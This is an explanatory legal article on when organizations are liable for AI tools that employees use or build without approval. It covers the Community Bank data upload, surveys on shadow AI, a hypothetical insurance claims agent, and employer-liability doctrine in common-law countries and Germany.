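# Organizational Liability for AI Systems That Employees Build or Deploy Without Authorization

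## What unauthorized AI systems are and how they cause harm

An unauthorized AI system is an AI tool, model or agent that staff build, connect or use for work without the approval their organization requires. Researchers and the trade press call such systems "shadow AI", after "shadow IT", the older term for software that a company's technology department never approved. When such a system exposes a customer's data or rejects a valid claim, the injured person will often seek compensation from the organization. The organization will often respond that it never allowed the system and did not know about it. Tort law, discrimination statutes and data protection law each have their own rules on whether that defense succeeds.

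The best-documented recent incident happened at Community Bank, which has branches in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia. In May 2026 an employee preparing a presentation uploaded a file of customer names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an AI application that the bank had not approved. The bank offered its staff an approved AI tool. According to *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI*, an article in the banking technology publication Tearsheet, the employee instead used a personal account on a personal device.

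Community Bank discovered the upload on May 5. On May 7 its parent company, CB Financial Services, decided that the volume and sensitivity of the data made the incident material, meaning important enough that investors should hear of it. It filed a public report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on May 11. The SEC's deadline for reporting a material cybersecurity incident is four business days from the decision that it is material, not from its discovery. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, identified the report as the first under this rule to result from unauthorized use of AI. Customers could still reach their accounts, payments still ran, and the company expected no material effect on its finances. It did not disclose how many customers the file covered or which application the employee had used.

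A month later, Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, reported that the bank said it had reached the vendor before a model could train on the data. Only the bank and the vendor are in a position to know whether this is true. If it is, the customers' loss may be small.

A notice dated May 12, *Community Bank Privacy Incident* (2026), invited affected customers to contact the firm Bryson Harris Suciu & DeMay about a possible class action, and a second firm, Cohen & Malad, also began looking into claims. No lawsuit or regulatory action over the incident appears to have become public since, and no court has ruled on whether the bank owes its customers anything. CB Financial Services (2026) reported net income of $4.3 million in its second-quarter results of July 27 and attributed no cost to the incident in its commentary.

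### Pasting, connecting, publishing

The simplest form of unauthorized use is giving data to an outside chatbot or similar application, as the Community Bank employee did. The provider then holds a copy under terms the employer never reviewed, and may keep it or train on it. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. An employee can also cause harm by copying a wrong answer from the chatbot into a letter or a credit file. In both cases, the model affects the outside world only through a person, who could in principle catch the mistake.

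That check weakens when an employee connects an agent to company accounts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out, such as a command line, a browser or a database connection. An agent on an employee's computer works with the employee's permissions, so it can read, change or send whatever the employee can. It can also write and schedule scripts that nobody has recorded. The harm may then come from a deletion, payment or message that no person chose to make.

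Other staff build and publish complete applications. Coding tools such as Lovable, Base44 and Replit produce working software from a description in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding, so an employee with no engineering training can put a customer database behind a web page. Outsiders may enter their details or rely on the information the application provides, and they cannot tell that the company whose name it bears never approved it. The typical failure is that anyone can open the page. Some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting, according to researchers interviewed by the news site Axios, and search engines have indexed many of these applications.

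### Banned, unaddressed, tolerated

"Without approval" covers three different situations. Some organizations have a written rule that forbids the tool or permits only tools on a list. Others have no written rule, or have one that covers buying software but not what staff build themselves. In the third situation, a line manager knows that an employee is breaking a rule and allows it, perhaps because the work gets done faster.

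These differences affect the organization's defense. If it had banned the system, it can argue that the employee disobeyed and that it had taken care to prevent the harm. If it had no rule, the employee did not disobey, and the lack of a rule may itself be the organization's failure. If a manager knew, the organization must explain why that manager's knowledge should not count as its own. Community Bank seems closest to the case of a ban because the employee bypassed an approved tool.

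Workplaces mix the three. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 32 executives, managers and other leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Only one organization reported no unapproved use, which it credited to blocking such tools early and thoroughly. Another tolerated experiments within broad limits. One leader admitted preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool, which makes it unclear who in that organization was responsible for objecting to such use.

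Motive also matters, because several rules depend on whether the employee was doing the employer's work. Staff who use these tools mostly are doing that work. Corey Gross of Q2 Holdings, which sells software to banks, told Tearsheet that employees bypass an approved tool when it does not get the job done. A vendor has reason to favor that explanation, but it fits what happened at Community Bank, where the employee was making a presentation, not stealing data.

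### How common it is

The most quoted figures come from surveys that ask employees about their own conduct. The largest, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, had about 48,000 respondents worldwide. According to Canale and Soulis's summary, 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, and 70% relied on free public tools, while 42% relied on tools from their employer. About 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

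The 44% is only a rough measure of unauthorized AI use. It includes employees who feed forbidden data to an approved chatbot but excludes those who use an unapproved chatbot at a company with no policy. People may also underreport conduct that could get them fired. The figure on concealment is more relevant to liability because an organization cannot supervise what its staff hide from it.

A 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn found a higher rate, with 78% of AI users bringing their own tools to work. But bringing a tool doesn't always break company rules, and both companies benefit if people believe that demand for workplace AI exceeds supply. IBM's findings call for similar caution because it sells security products. In its 2025 study of organizations that had suffered data breaches, shadow AI played a part in the breach at one in five. Just 37% had rules for managing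 AI or for finding tools that staff used without approval. Breaches cost organizations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average, but companies that fail to control AI may also be careless about security generally, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra cost is due to shadow AI.

Unapproved agents are harder to count. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of none in interviews held between December 2025 and April 2026, only of people using public chatbots. One interviewee estimated that close to 80 or 90% of staff did so. But the interviewees were leaders in heavily regulated industries, and leaders can report only what reaches them. A security vendor examined nearly 10,000 software developers' machines and found that about half had at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an AI model access to a tool or a store of data. Some of these servers were missing from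 the employer's central inventory. Developers adopt such tools early, so this share is a poor guide to the typical office, and detection software finds only some of what is installed.

The main evidence on published applications is a scan that Red Access, an Israeli security company, made public in May 2026. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, the company counted 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with tools from Netlify, Replit, Lovable and Base44. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, held sensitive corporate data. Red Access found them while researching shadow AI for its customers, and it has an obvious interest in the subject. Axios checked several exposed applications itself. One held a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, another described clinical trials under way across the United Kingdom, and a third contained a cabinet supplier's unredacted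 conversations with its customers. Red Access also listed a hospital's summaries of doctor-patient conversations, and conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children.

The platforms disputed the scan's significance. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that public applications are expected to be reachable on the internet. Base44 complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses needed to check the findings, and said that the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose. These objections bear on whether the platforms have a security flaw, but they do less to answer the concern that anyone who found the page could read patients' conversations. Some of the applications went offline once their owners heard about the exposure. The scan is also limited as evidence of unauthorized use by employees. Red Access counted applications, not employers,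 and its total of 5,000 includes personal projects such as one person's plan for a vacation in Belgium. The total also doesn't separate systems that a company approved but secured badly from systems it never knew it had.

### The legal terms

Tort law deals with wrongs people do to one another outside any contract. Countries with a civil code usually call it delict or extra-contractual liability. In negligence, the ordinary tort claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached that duty, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A customer of a bank or insurer may also have a claim in contract, because the company makes promises to its customers, but someone who is not a customer and whose details were in its files has no contract to rely on.

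An organization is directly liable for its own breach, such as setting no rules, ignoring warnings, or leaving records open to any program. Vicarious liability requires no breach by the employer. It makes the employer liable for an employee's wrong because of the relationship between them and the link between the wrong and the job. A careful employer may therefore be vicariously liable for a careless employee. An employer that secured its records badly may be directly liable even if the employee was not negligent.

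Strict liability is liability without fault. Makers of defective products are the usual example. The injured person must prove the defect and the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Vicarious liability is strict for the employer, but it normally still depends on a wrong by the employee.

A defendant pays damages to the injured person, and courts ordinarily base the amount on the person's loss. A fine goes to the state, which bases the amount on the seriousness of the violation, so a regulator can impose one even if no customer has lost anything. Statutes in some US states give each victim of a data breach a fixed sum without proof of harm, so an organization can owe a large total if the breach affects many people.

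The terms apply to different parts of the Community Bank incident. WSGR Data Advisor says customers might sue for negligence, breach of an implied contract, invasion of privacy or violation of state consumer protection law. It also anticipates arguments about whether the bank had reasonable AI policies, enforced them and backed them with technical controls. These arguments concern the bank's own conduct, and so its direct liability. Federal rules also require financial institutions to safeguard customer information, and a regulator could enforce those rules even if no one sues. If the vendor did delete the file in time, customers claiming negligence may find it hardest to show that they suffered any loss.

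### The claims handler's agent

In a hypothetical case, a claims handler at an insurance company has a backlog of home and accident claims. The handler uses an AI coding tool to build an agent and connects it to the customer records through the handler's own login. The agent reads each new claim, compares it with the policy wording, and writes to the customer from the company's address. The handler does not consult the technology, legal or compliance departments. For the first few days the handler reads every letter before it goes out, then stops because they look right. To track progress, the handler also has the coding tool make a small web page listing the open claims, and leaves it on the default setting, which is public.

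The agent misreads an exclusion for water damage and refuses customers whose policies cover the damage. One customer pays for the repairs out of savings, while the damage spreads in the home of another who cannot afford them. Anyone with the web page's URL can also read names, home addresses and the medical details in the accident claims. The files include the names of people who never bought a policy, such as a neighbor who saw an accident.

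The handler wanted to clear the backlog and gained nothing personally. The insurer's position depends on what it had prohibited or allowed. It may have forbidden staff to connect outside AI to customer records, or its policy may cover only the software it buys. Or the handler's line manager may have noticed the falling backlog, asked how it was done, and told the handler to carry on. In each case, senior management learns of the agent only when a refused customer complains, although the insurer's logs had for weeks recorded a single login opening hundreds of files a night.

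## Vicarious liability in common-law countries

Common-law countries, such as England, the United States, Canada and Australia, take much of their tort law from court decisions instead of a code. To hold an employer vicariously liable in these countries, a claimant must prove that the wrongdoer was an employee or something close to one, that the employee committed a tort, and that the tort was closely enough connected with the job. The employee is liable too, but claimants usually pursue the employer because few employees could pay for serious damage.

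The employment relationship is rarely in dispute when a member of staff built the system, but it matters when a consultant or temporary worker did. English courts extend vicarious liability to relationships "akin to employment", but the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2020, in a case about a doctor who examined job applicants for Barclays Bank, that it does not cover genuine independent contractors. In *Bird v DP* (2024), the High Court of Australia confined the rule to employees, according to the law firm Russell Kennedy. A long-term consultant who quietly connects an AI agent to a client's records might therefore make the client vicariously liable in England but not in Australia.

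It is harder to establish that the employee committed a tort. Breaking the employer's AI policy is not a tort against a customer, because the employee's duty to follow the policy is owed to the employer. The customer must show that the employee failed to take the care owed to the customer, or committed some other tort such as a breach of privacy. The claims handler in the insurance example stopped reading the letters and left a page of accident records open to the public, both of which look careless.

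Even so, negligence law restricts recovery for purely financial loss, and courts often find that an individual claims handler owes policyholders no personal duty to avoid causing it. A policyholder whose claim the agent refused will usually do better suing the insurer for breach of contract. The insurer itself promised to pay valid claims, so the handler's lack of permission to use the agent is a weak defense. Vicarious liability matters more to someone without a policy, such as the neighbor named in the accident files.

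### Bans on how the work is done and bans on what the work is

An employer's ban on the conduct is not a complete defense, though employers often raise it. English judges established this in 1862 in *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*. The company had given the drivers of its horse-drawn buses printed cards forbidding them to race with or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus to hold it back, and damaged it. The company was liable because he was doing the driving it had hired him to do, and he blocked the rival to win passengers for the company. It would not have been liable if he had acted out of private spite.

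The employer's rule in *Canadian Pacific Railway v Lockhart* (1942) is closer to a modern technology policy. The railway forbade its staff to drive uninsured private cars on company business. A carpenter and handyman drove his own uninsured car to a job anyway and injured Lockhart through careless driving. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, found the railway liable. The carpenter had to travel to his work, and the rule restricted only how he did so. He could have made the same trip in the same car without breaking the rule if the car had been insured.

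In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had put up notices forbidding its milkmen to take children on their vehicles. A milkman nevertheless paid a 13-year-old boy to help with deliveries, and the boy was hurt because the milkman drove carelessly. The English Court of Appeal held the dairy liable by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the boy was helping to deliver the milk, which was the dairy's business. The dissenting judge relied on earlier cases in which drivers had given lifts against orders and their employers were not liable to the injured passengers. Lord Denning, in the majority, replied that those cases were different because a driver who gives a stranger a lift does nothing for the employer.

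A ban does protect the employer when it defines the limits of the job. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus conductor under express orders not to drive moved a bus and caused an accident. The employer was not liable because the conductor's job was to collect fares, not to drive.

Most corporate AI policies resemble the bus company's cards. A rule such as "Do not put customer data into unapproved tools" governs how a claims handler processes claims, and a handler who breaks it is still processing them. If the insurer also supplies an approved tool for the same work, as Community Bank did for its staff, the ban looks even more like the railway's insurance rule, since it only limits which tool the handler uses. But if only senior handlers may refuse claims above a certain amount and a junior handler's AI agent refuses one, the insurer can argue that the decision was never part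 of the junior handler's job.

The insurer's best argument from these cases is that it hired the handler to assess claims, and that building software belongs to another department, as driving did in *Iqbal*. The outcome then depends on how generally a court describes the act. The act falls outside the job if the court describes it as writing and deploying software, but inside if the court describes it as answering claims with the help of software. Courts have no formula for this choice. In *Bazley v Curry* (1999) the Supreme Court of Canada criticized an English ruling because its reasoning depended on how generally it described the employee's act.

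*Lockhart* supports the injured person's claim, since the carpenter was not hired as a driver either. Wrong claim decisions harmed the refused customers, and making those decisions correctly was the handler's job. Liability for the public web page is less clear, because publishing customer records online is further from a claims handler's work, although the handler made the page to keep track of that work.

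### A deliberate leak: the Morrisons case

The leading English decision on vicarious liability for leaked data is the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), in which an employee with legitimate access to a large file put it where his employer never meant it to go. The case did not involve AI. According to the Court's press summary, Andrew Skelton worked on the internal audit team of Morrisons, a supermarket chain. In July 2013 he received a verbal warning for minor misconduct and came to resent the company. That November, as in the previous year, Morrisons gave him the task of sending its outside auditors the payroll data for its entire workforce.

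Skelton sent the data but kept a copy, which he took home on a personal USB stick, according to the UK Supreme Court's case page. The file covered about 126,000 employees, with their names, dates of birth, bank details and salaries, as the law firm TLT recounts in *Supreme Court hands down long-awaited judgment in Morrisons data breach claim*. Early in 2014 he uploaded it to a public file-sharing website. He then sent it anonymously to three newspapers, posing as a worried member of the public who had found it online. None printed it, and one alerted Morrisons, which had the file taken down and called the police. Skelton was sentenced to eight years in prison.

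More than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons for breach of the Data Protection Act 1998, misuse of private information and breach of confidence. They argued that Morrisons was itself at fault and that it was also vicariously liable for Skelton. The trial judge found no fault in Morrisons but held it vicariously liable on all three claims, and the Court of Appeal agreed. In April 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, in a judgment by Lord Reed.

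Lord Reed started from the established "close connection" test, under which an employer is liable if the wrong is so closely connected with acts the employee was authorized to do that a court may fairly regard it as done in the ordinary course of employment. The lower courts had relied on an earlier case against the same company, *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), in which an attendant at a Morrisons gas station assaulted a customer. The court in that case had considered the "field of activities" the employer had entrusted to the attendant, noted an unbroken sequence of events, and said that motive was irrelevant.

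The UK Supreme Court held that the judges below had read those remarks too broadly. Disclosing the data online was not part of Skelton's field of activities, because Morrisons had never authorized him to do it. An unbroken chain of events from the payroll task to the upload did not make the two closely connected. Motive had been irrelevant in *Mohamud* only because the attendant was purporting to act on his employer's business. In Skelton's case, it mattered a great deal whether he was acting for Morrisons or for purely personal reasons. He was pursuing a vendetta against the company, and Morrisons was not liable merely because his job gave him the opportunity.

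The close connection test covers acts the employer did not authorize, so the sentence about authority in *Morrisons* does not clear an employer just because it had forbidden the AI system an employee used. That reading, which the employer's lawyers will want to rely on, would clear an employer whenever an employee broke a rule, and *Limpus* would be wrong. The court judged how closely the upload was connected with sending the payroll file to the auditors by looking at what Skelton was trying to achieve. The Community Bank employee was preparing a presentation for work, so *Morrisons* helps that bank much less than the similar data might suggest.

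The court also rejected the argument that the Data Protection Act ruled out vicarious liability. Skelton had become a controller of the copied data, with duties of his own, and nothing in the Act dealt with the position of a controller's employer. These remarks did not decide the case, since Morrisons had already won, but they leave open the possibility that an employer is vicariously liable when an employee's breach is closely connected with the job. Data protection law determines whether the employer is also liable as a controller itself.

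### American, Canadian and Australian tests

Most American courts consider whether the employee intended to serve the employer. Many follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 7.07, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or do something else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

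The Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024) illustrates the test. An employee at a McDonald's shouted a racial slur at two customers in the parking lot after a quarrel about a cup of ice. The court quoted examples from the official comments to the Restatement. If a restaurant manager dealing with a complaint slams a fist into a stack of trays and one hits the customer, the restaurant is liable because the outburst was incidental to the manager's work. If the manager follows the customer into the parking lot and attacks, the restaurant is not liable. The court treated the slur like the parking-lot attack and ruled for the restaurant's owner.

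The comments are consistent with the English bus and milk cases on bans. Disregarding the employer's instructions or being careless does not by itself take an employee's conduct outside the scope of employment. But the Maine court also gave the employer's rules some weight as evidence. A clear, vigorously enforced policy against discrimination made it less plausible that the employee discriminated to serve the employer, while an unenforced policy could support the customer's case. This reasoning fits unauthorized AI less well than racial abuse, because an enforced ban on outside agents does little to show that a handler who used one to clear a backlog of claims was not working for the insurer.

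The Maine court added that factors from the older Restatement (Second) remain useful in negligence cases. They include whether employees of that kind commonly do such things, whether the employer had reason to expect it, who supplied the instrument that caused the harm, and how far the employee departed from the normal method. Surveys showing that employees widely bring their own AI tools to work would help a claimant on the first two factors. On the third, the insurer supplied the login and the records but not the coding tool.

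Montana's courts apply a similar rule. Under a 2022 opinion posted by the National Indian Law Library (2022), an unauthorized act can fall within the scope of employment if it was incidental to authorized work and at least partly meant to serve the employer. California is the best-known exception to the emphasis on purpose. Its courts look at whether the wrong arose out of the work and do not require a motive to serve the employer.

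Canadian courts emphasize risk. English and Canadian judges traditionally asked whether an unauthorized act was an improper "mode" of doing an authorized one. In *Bazley*, an employee of a children's home had sexually abused children there, which is hard to describe as a way of caring for them. The Supreme Court of Canada told judges to look first at precedent. If precedent does not settle the case, they should ask whether the employer's enterprise created or increased the risk of the wrong, and whether that risk is significantly connected to the wrong. A connection in time and place alone is not enough, according to a passage of the judgment reproduced by the legal research company Alexi. For deliberate wrongs, relevant factors include the opportunity the job gave the employee, the power it conferred over the victim, the victim's vulnerability, and whether the act furthered the employer's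 aims.

The Insurance Corporation of British Columbia (ICBC), a public body that insures the province's drivers, lost under this test in the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Insurance Corporation of British Columbia v. Ari* (2023), which concerned an employee's misuse of customer records. In 2011, claims adjuster Candy Rheaume used license plate numbers to look up 78 customers without a business reason. She sold information to a man who paid her $25 or more per plate. Buyers passed it on to people who believed the vehicles belonged to police officers, and arsonists, gunmen and vandals then attacked the homes and vehicles of 13 of the customers.

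ICBC argued that it had done everything right, because Rheaume had agreed to follow its privacy policies and had completed a privacy tutorial in 2010. It also urged the court to follow a UK case on an employee's unauthorized disclosure of confidential information. The court dismissed the appeal, finding that ICBC had materially created the risk and that Rheaume's conduct was sufficiently related to her authorized duties. A 2010 pilot project had already found staff looking at customer records improperly, but ICBC did not act on the project's recommendations until 2012. The courts had struck out a separate claim that ICBC was negligent, so ICBC's liability rested entirely on Rheaume's wrong.

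The Morrisons employees lost on facts that were similar in some ways. In both cases, the employee used access that came with the job for personal ends. One difference is that Skelton had finished the task that gave him the data, while searching the database was part of Rheaume's everyday work. The Canadian judges also gave much more weight to the risk the employer had created. According to BC Injury Law's *Court of Appeal Upholds Damages Against ICBC*, the trial court awarded $15,000 to each person affected, plus any losses they could prove, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award.

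The High Court of Australia has rejected both the English and the Canadian emphasis. In *Prince Alfred College v ADC* (2016), a case about abuse at a boarding school, it instead asked whether the role the employer assigned to the employee, including the position it gave the employee in relation to the victim, provided the "occasion" for the wrong. *Vicarious liability in the UK Supreme Court and High Court of Australia*, a commentary on later rulings in both countries, contrasts this test with the English one.

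The court applied its approach to carelessness in *CCIG Investments Pty Ltd v. Schokman* (2023). The employer required Schokman to live in shared staff accommodation, where a colleague urinated on him while he slept. This set off an attack of cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control. A Queensland appeal court held the employer liable because the colleague occupied the room under his employment contract. The High Court unanimously reversed that decision because sharing a room did not connect the wrong closely enough to the colleague's employment. *High Court unanimously finds for WorkCover in unusual vicarious liability case*, by the employer's law firm, Cooper Grace Ward, describes the required link as a sensible connection with employment. By the same reasoning, an employee does not build an AI agent in the course of employment merely by building it at an office desk during working hours.

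### Three versions of the claims handler

The differences between these tests hardly matter while the handler is trying to help, but they do once the motive changes. In a second version of the insurance example, the handler copies customer records to train a claims-reading program that the handler hopes to sell. In a third, the handler has been passed over for promotion and builds an agent that refuses valid claims and publishes the accident files to embarrass the insurer. In each version, the agent runs through the handler's own login and harms the same people.

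| Country | Handler clearing the backlog | Handler building a product to sell | Handler out for revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Probably liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| United States, under section 7.07 | Probably liable | Not liable, unless the project was partly for the insurer | Not liable |
| Canada | Probably liable | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Australia | Probably liable | Unclear, probably not liable | Unclear, probably not liable |

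These are predictions from older cases, and they assume that the handler committed a tort. For the helpful handler, the reasoning is the same everywhere. Deciding claims was the job, the agent was a bad way of doing it, and the insurer benefited. A ban would not change the answer, although the English argument that software belongs to another department would carry more weight if the agent had done something other than decide claims. That argument would be much weaker if the line manager had told the handler to carry on, because a manager with authority over the work would have accepted the agent as a way of doing it.

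The handler with a product to sell resembles Rheaume, the adjuster who sold license plate details, so a Canadian court would probably find a strong enough link between the records and the wrong. An English court would probably find that the job merely gave the handler an opportunity. Motives are often less clear. A handler might build the program to reduce the backlog and only later think of selling it. Under section 7.07, the insurer can still be liable if the handler meant to serve any purpose of the insurer at the time of the wrong. English law is less explicit about mixed motives, but the Supreme Court in Morrisons referred to "purely personal reasons", which does not describe a handler who is partly doing the insurer's work.

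The countries differ most on revenge. Morrisons is almost a direct precedent for the English answer. The Canadian answer is less certain than the table may suggest, because Rheaume wanted money, not to harm her employer, and an act that works against the employer's aims counts against liability under *Bazley*. However, *Bazley* itself held the employer liable for an employee's abuse of children, which did not serve the children's home's aims either. In Australia, the customer would have to argue that the handler's special role, with control over customers' records and claims, gave the occasion for the wrong. A court could equally find that the role gave only an opportunity, as in Schokman's case.

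In England and most of the United States, the neighbor whose medical details appear on the public page has a better claim against the insurer if the handler meant well than if the handler was malicious, which is odd because the harm is the same. A defender of the rule would say that an employer should pay for mistakes made in doing its work, but that anyone with a grudge and access could take revenge. Canadian judges would reply that the employer created that access.

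In Canada, British Columbia's Privacy Act makes it a tort to violate someone's privacy "wilfully", even without proof of damage. Rheaume plainly did so, but a handler who opens records to process claims and then overlooks a default setting probably does not. The neighbor would have to sue for negligence instead and prove a loss, so the $15,000 award is a poor guide to the cost of an accidental exposure.

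### When the employee was careful and the AI still caused harm

Suppose the handler tests the agent on hundreds of old claims, keeps records, and reads every letter before it goes out. The provider then changes the underlying model, and the agent begins to misread an unusual clause in a way that a competent handler checking the letters would not notice. A customer loses money, but the handler has not been negligent. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, so the customer cannot hold the insurer vicariously liable.

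In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected the view that present English law makes the insurer vicariously liable for the AI agent itself. The Taskforce is an expert group chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, with support from the Ministry of Justice. It published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on July 7, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

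According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce reasons that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable for the harm. An AI is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so an employer cannot be vicariously liable for it. The employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee's negligent misuse of AI. The law firm Slaughter and May says that if nobody was at fault, the loss generally stays with the person who suffered it. The main exceptions are contracts, defective products and a few duties that an organization cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients.

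The size of this gap depends on how easily a court will find the employee careless. The barrister Anirudh Mandagere sets out the Taskforce's approach in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). A court may look at what testing took place and whether it was reasonable to choose that model, or to use AI at all. Professionals can be negligent if they fail to check an output before giving it to a client, or put confidential information into an insecure system. Most people who build an unauthorized agent will struggle on some of these points, because the approval process they avoided often includes testing and security checks. Inexperience will not excuse them either. English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and a claims handler who takes on a software engineer's work can expect similar treatment.

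Mandagere describes two further points that help the injured person. A court may judge the claimant's evidence benevolently where the defendant's own breach has made something difficult to prove. The Taskforce suggests that this could apply to a developer who should have recorded an AI's inputs and did not. The Taskforce also compares an autonomous AI with a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually break the chain of causation back to a careless adult. So an employee who carelessly releases an agent cannot easily escape liability by saying that the agent made the decision. But the negligence claim may still fail if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted how the software would go wrong.

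In a 2023 article, *Employed Algorithms*, the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed a way to close the gap. He would treat an algorithm as a company's employee for purposes of liability if the company exercises substantial control over it and draws substantial benefits from it. The company would be liable for harm the algorithm caused, as it would be for harm caused by a human employee, and could not reduce its liability by replacing people with software.

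The proposal fits an approved system better than an unauthorized one. The insurer in the example benefits from the handler's agent because the backlog shrinks, but it is much less clear that the insurer controls an agent it doesn't know about. The insurer owns the records and could shut off the handler's login at any time, but Diamantis's definition concerns control that the company actually exercises. If courts required actual control, the proposal would be weakest for people harmed by the systems that organizations supervise least.

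Martin Petrin, a professor of corporate governance at York University in Canada, doubts that the change is necessary. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026), Petrin argues that gaps in which a court can attribute the harm to no human or company are possible but likely rare, because harm can generally be traced to some corporate failure in design, training, testing, warning, selection, deployment or supervision. Petrin accepts two narrow exceptions, which are cases where everybody took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, and offenses that require intent or knowledge that no person had. Even if the law made AI an agent, claimants would still have to show that the AI had committed every element of a wrong and had acted within its assigned tasks. Petrin sees no sign that courts or legislatures are moving in that direction.

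Petrin's argument is persuasive for companies that choose their own systems, because a claimant can criticize each choice. Much of the list does not apply to an insurer whose employee used an unauthorized agent, because the insurer did not select, test or deploy it. A claimant can then criticize only the handler's conduct and the insurer's supervision. The handler will usually have been careless, which makes the insurer vicariously liable for the harm. If the handler was careful, the refused policyholder can still sue on the policy, but the neighbor has no contract and can succeed in negligence only by showing fault in how the insurer ran its own business.

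## Employer liability under civil codes

Civil-law countries set out employer liability in a few lines of their civil code, the statute that covers most private law, and leave the courts to interpret them. Under the codes of Germany, France, the Netherlands and Japan, an employee's breach of the employer's ban does not by itself free the employer from liability. The codes differ on whether an employer can avoid liability by proving that it supervised its staff well, and on how much of the loss it can recover from the employee.

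### Germany: a presumption the employer can rebut

Under section 831 of the German Civil Code (BGB), an employer must compensate a third party whom an employee unlawfully harms while carrying out a task. The employer is not liable if it proves that it chose the employee with reasonable care and took the same care over any equipment it had to provide and any work it had to direct. It is also not liable if the harm would have happened even with that care. Liability under this section therefore rests on the employer's own fault, which the court presumes.

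The employer can be liable even if the employee was not careless. The claimant has to show only that the employee unlawfully caused the injury, and the employer must then prove that the employee behaved properly. This helps people harmed by software that nobody documented. The neighbor whose medical details appeared on the claims handler's web page would have to prove in England that the handler was negligent, whereas in Germany any doubt on that point would count against the insurer.

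Germany's highest civil court, the BGH (1970), held that employees do not leave their functions merely by defying orders, even on purpose. A business owner had sent his brother to fetch ten tonnes of coal by lorry and, by his own account, had expressly forbidden him to use the trailer. The brother used it anyway, and on a wet bend it skidded into a car and badly injured the driver. He had hitched up the trailer to avoid a second journey, so the court found that his act had an "intrinsic connection" with fetching the coal. A claims handler who connects a forbidden AI agent to the claims system to clear a backlog has much the same motive.

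A ban can still defeat some claims. The BGH (1964) ruled against the family of a man who died while riding in a lorry whose driver was under orders not to carry passengers. The man knew the driver and had no good reason to assume that the employer would agree to a long night journey. The court accepted that the employer might have been liable to someone in the street. Refused policyholders and the neighbor resemble the person in the street because they never chose to rely on the handler's private arrangement.

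The employer's best defense is therefore its own care, and the outcome depends on what it did after hiring. The University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a digest of German rulings, includes two cases from the 1960s with opposite outcomes. A butcher escaped liability for a delivery driver's collision because he and his representative often rode along, which made covert checks unnecessary. A bus company lost after its driver injured a passenger on an icy road. It had trained the driver, but the court also expected warnings and inspections. An insurer that circulates an AI policy and runs a yearly course is in a similar position to the bus company. An insurer whose managers regularly read a sample of each handler's letters and ask how the handler wrote them has a better chance of escaping liability.

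Section 831 makes it easier for large employers to avoid liability. The BGH (1951) considered a case in which a landowner's manager had sent out a 16-year-old laborer with a horse that bolted and injured someone. The court reasoned that the owner of a large enterprise cannot select and supervise everyone, so it need only prove that it took care in selecting and supervising the manager it appointed. Critics objected that a wealthy business could then avoid paying while its managers had too little money to pay instead. The court replied that the code made no exception for large enterprises.

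It did, however, limit this defense by requiring the owner to set up a system of controls. If the organization is defective, the owner is liable under section 823, the code's general rule on fault. Twenty years later, in a ruling that the University of Texas School of Law publishes in translation, the BGH applied this duty to a construction company whose excavator had broken a gas pipe. The explosion damaged a house so badly that it had to be demolished. The engineer in charge was well qualified, and the supervisor had been with the company for 27 years. This did not excuse the company, because it had never given them clear instructions on how to find out where the pipes ran. The instructions should have told them, for instance, not to rely on general information given by word of mouth.

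By analogy, an insurer cannot rely only on having hired competent claims handlers. It must also have told them which tools they may use with customer records and who can approve a new one. But the court stressed the exceptional danger of gas, so courts may demand less where the risk is an incorrect letter.

A claimant who has a contract with the employer does not need section 831. Under section 278, the fault of anyone a party uses to perform its contract counts as the party's own, and according to Saarland University's teaching materials, the party has no excuse available. The refused policyholder can therefore claim the insurance money and any losses the delay caused, without arguing about supervision. In the 1951 case the BGH refused to extend this stricter rule to tort. The contract matters all the more because German tort law protects purely financial interests only indirectly. Section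 278 refers to persons, though, and German scholars disagree about whether courts should extend it to software when the handler was not at fault.

The neighbor has no contract with the insurer, so the insurer can still try to prove that it took proper care. German courts treat privacy as part of a general right of personality, which section 823 protects, so the claim does not necessarily fail if the neighbor has no financial loss.

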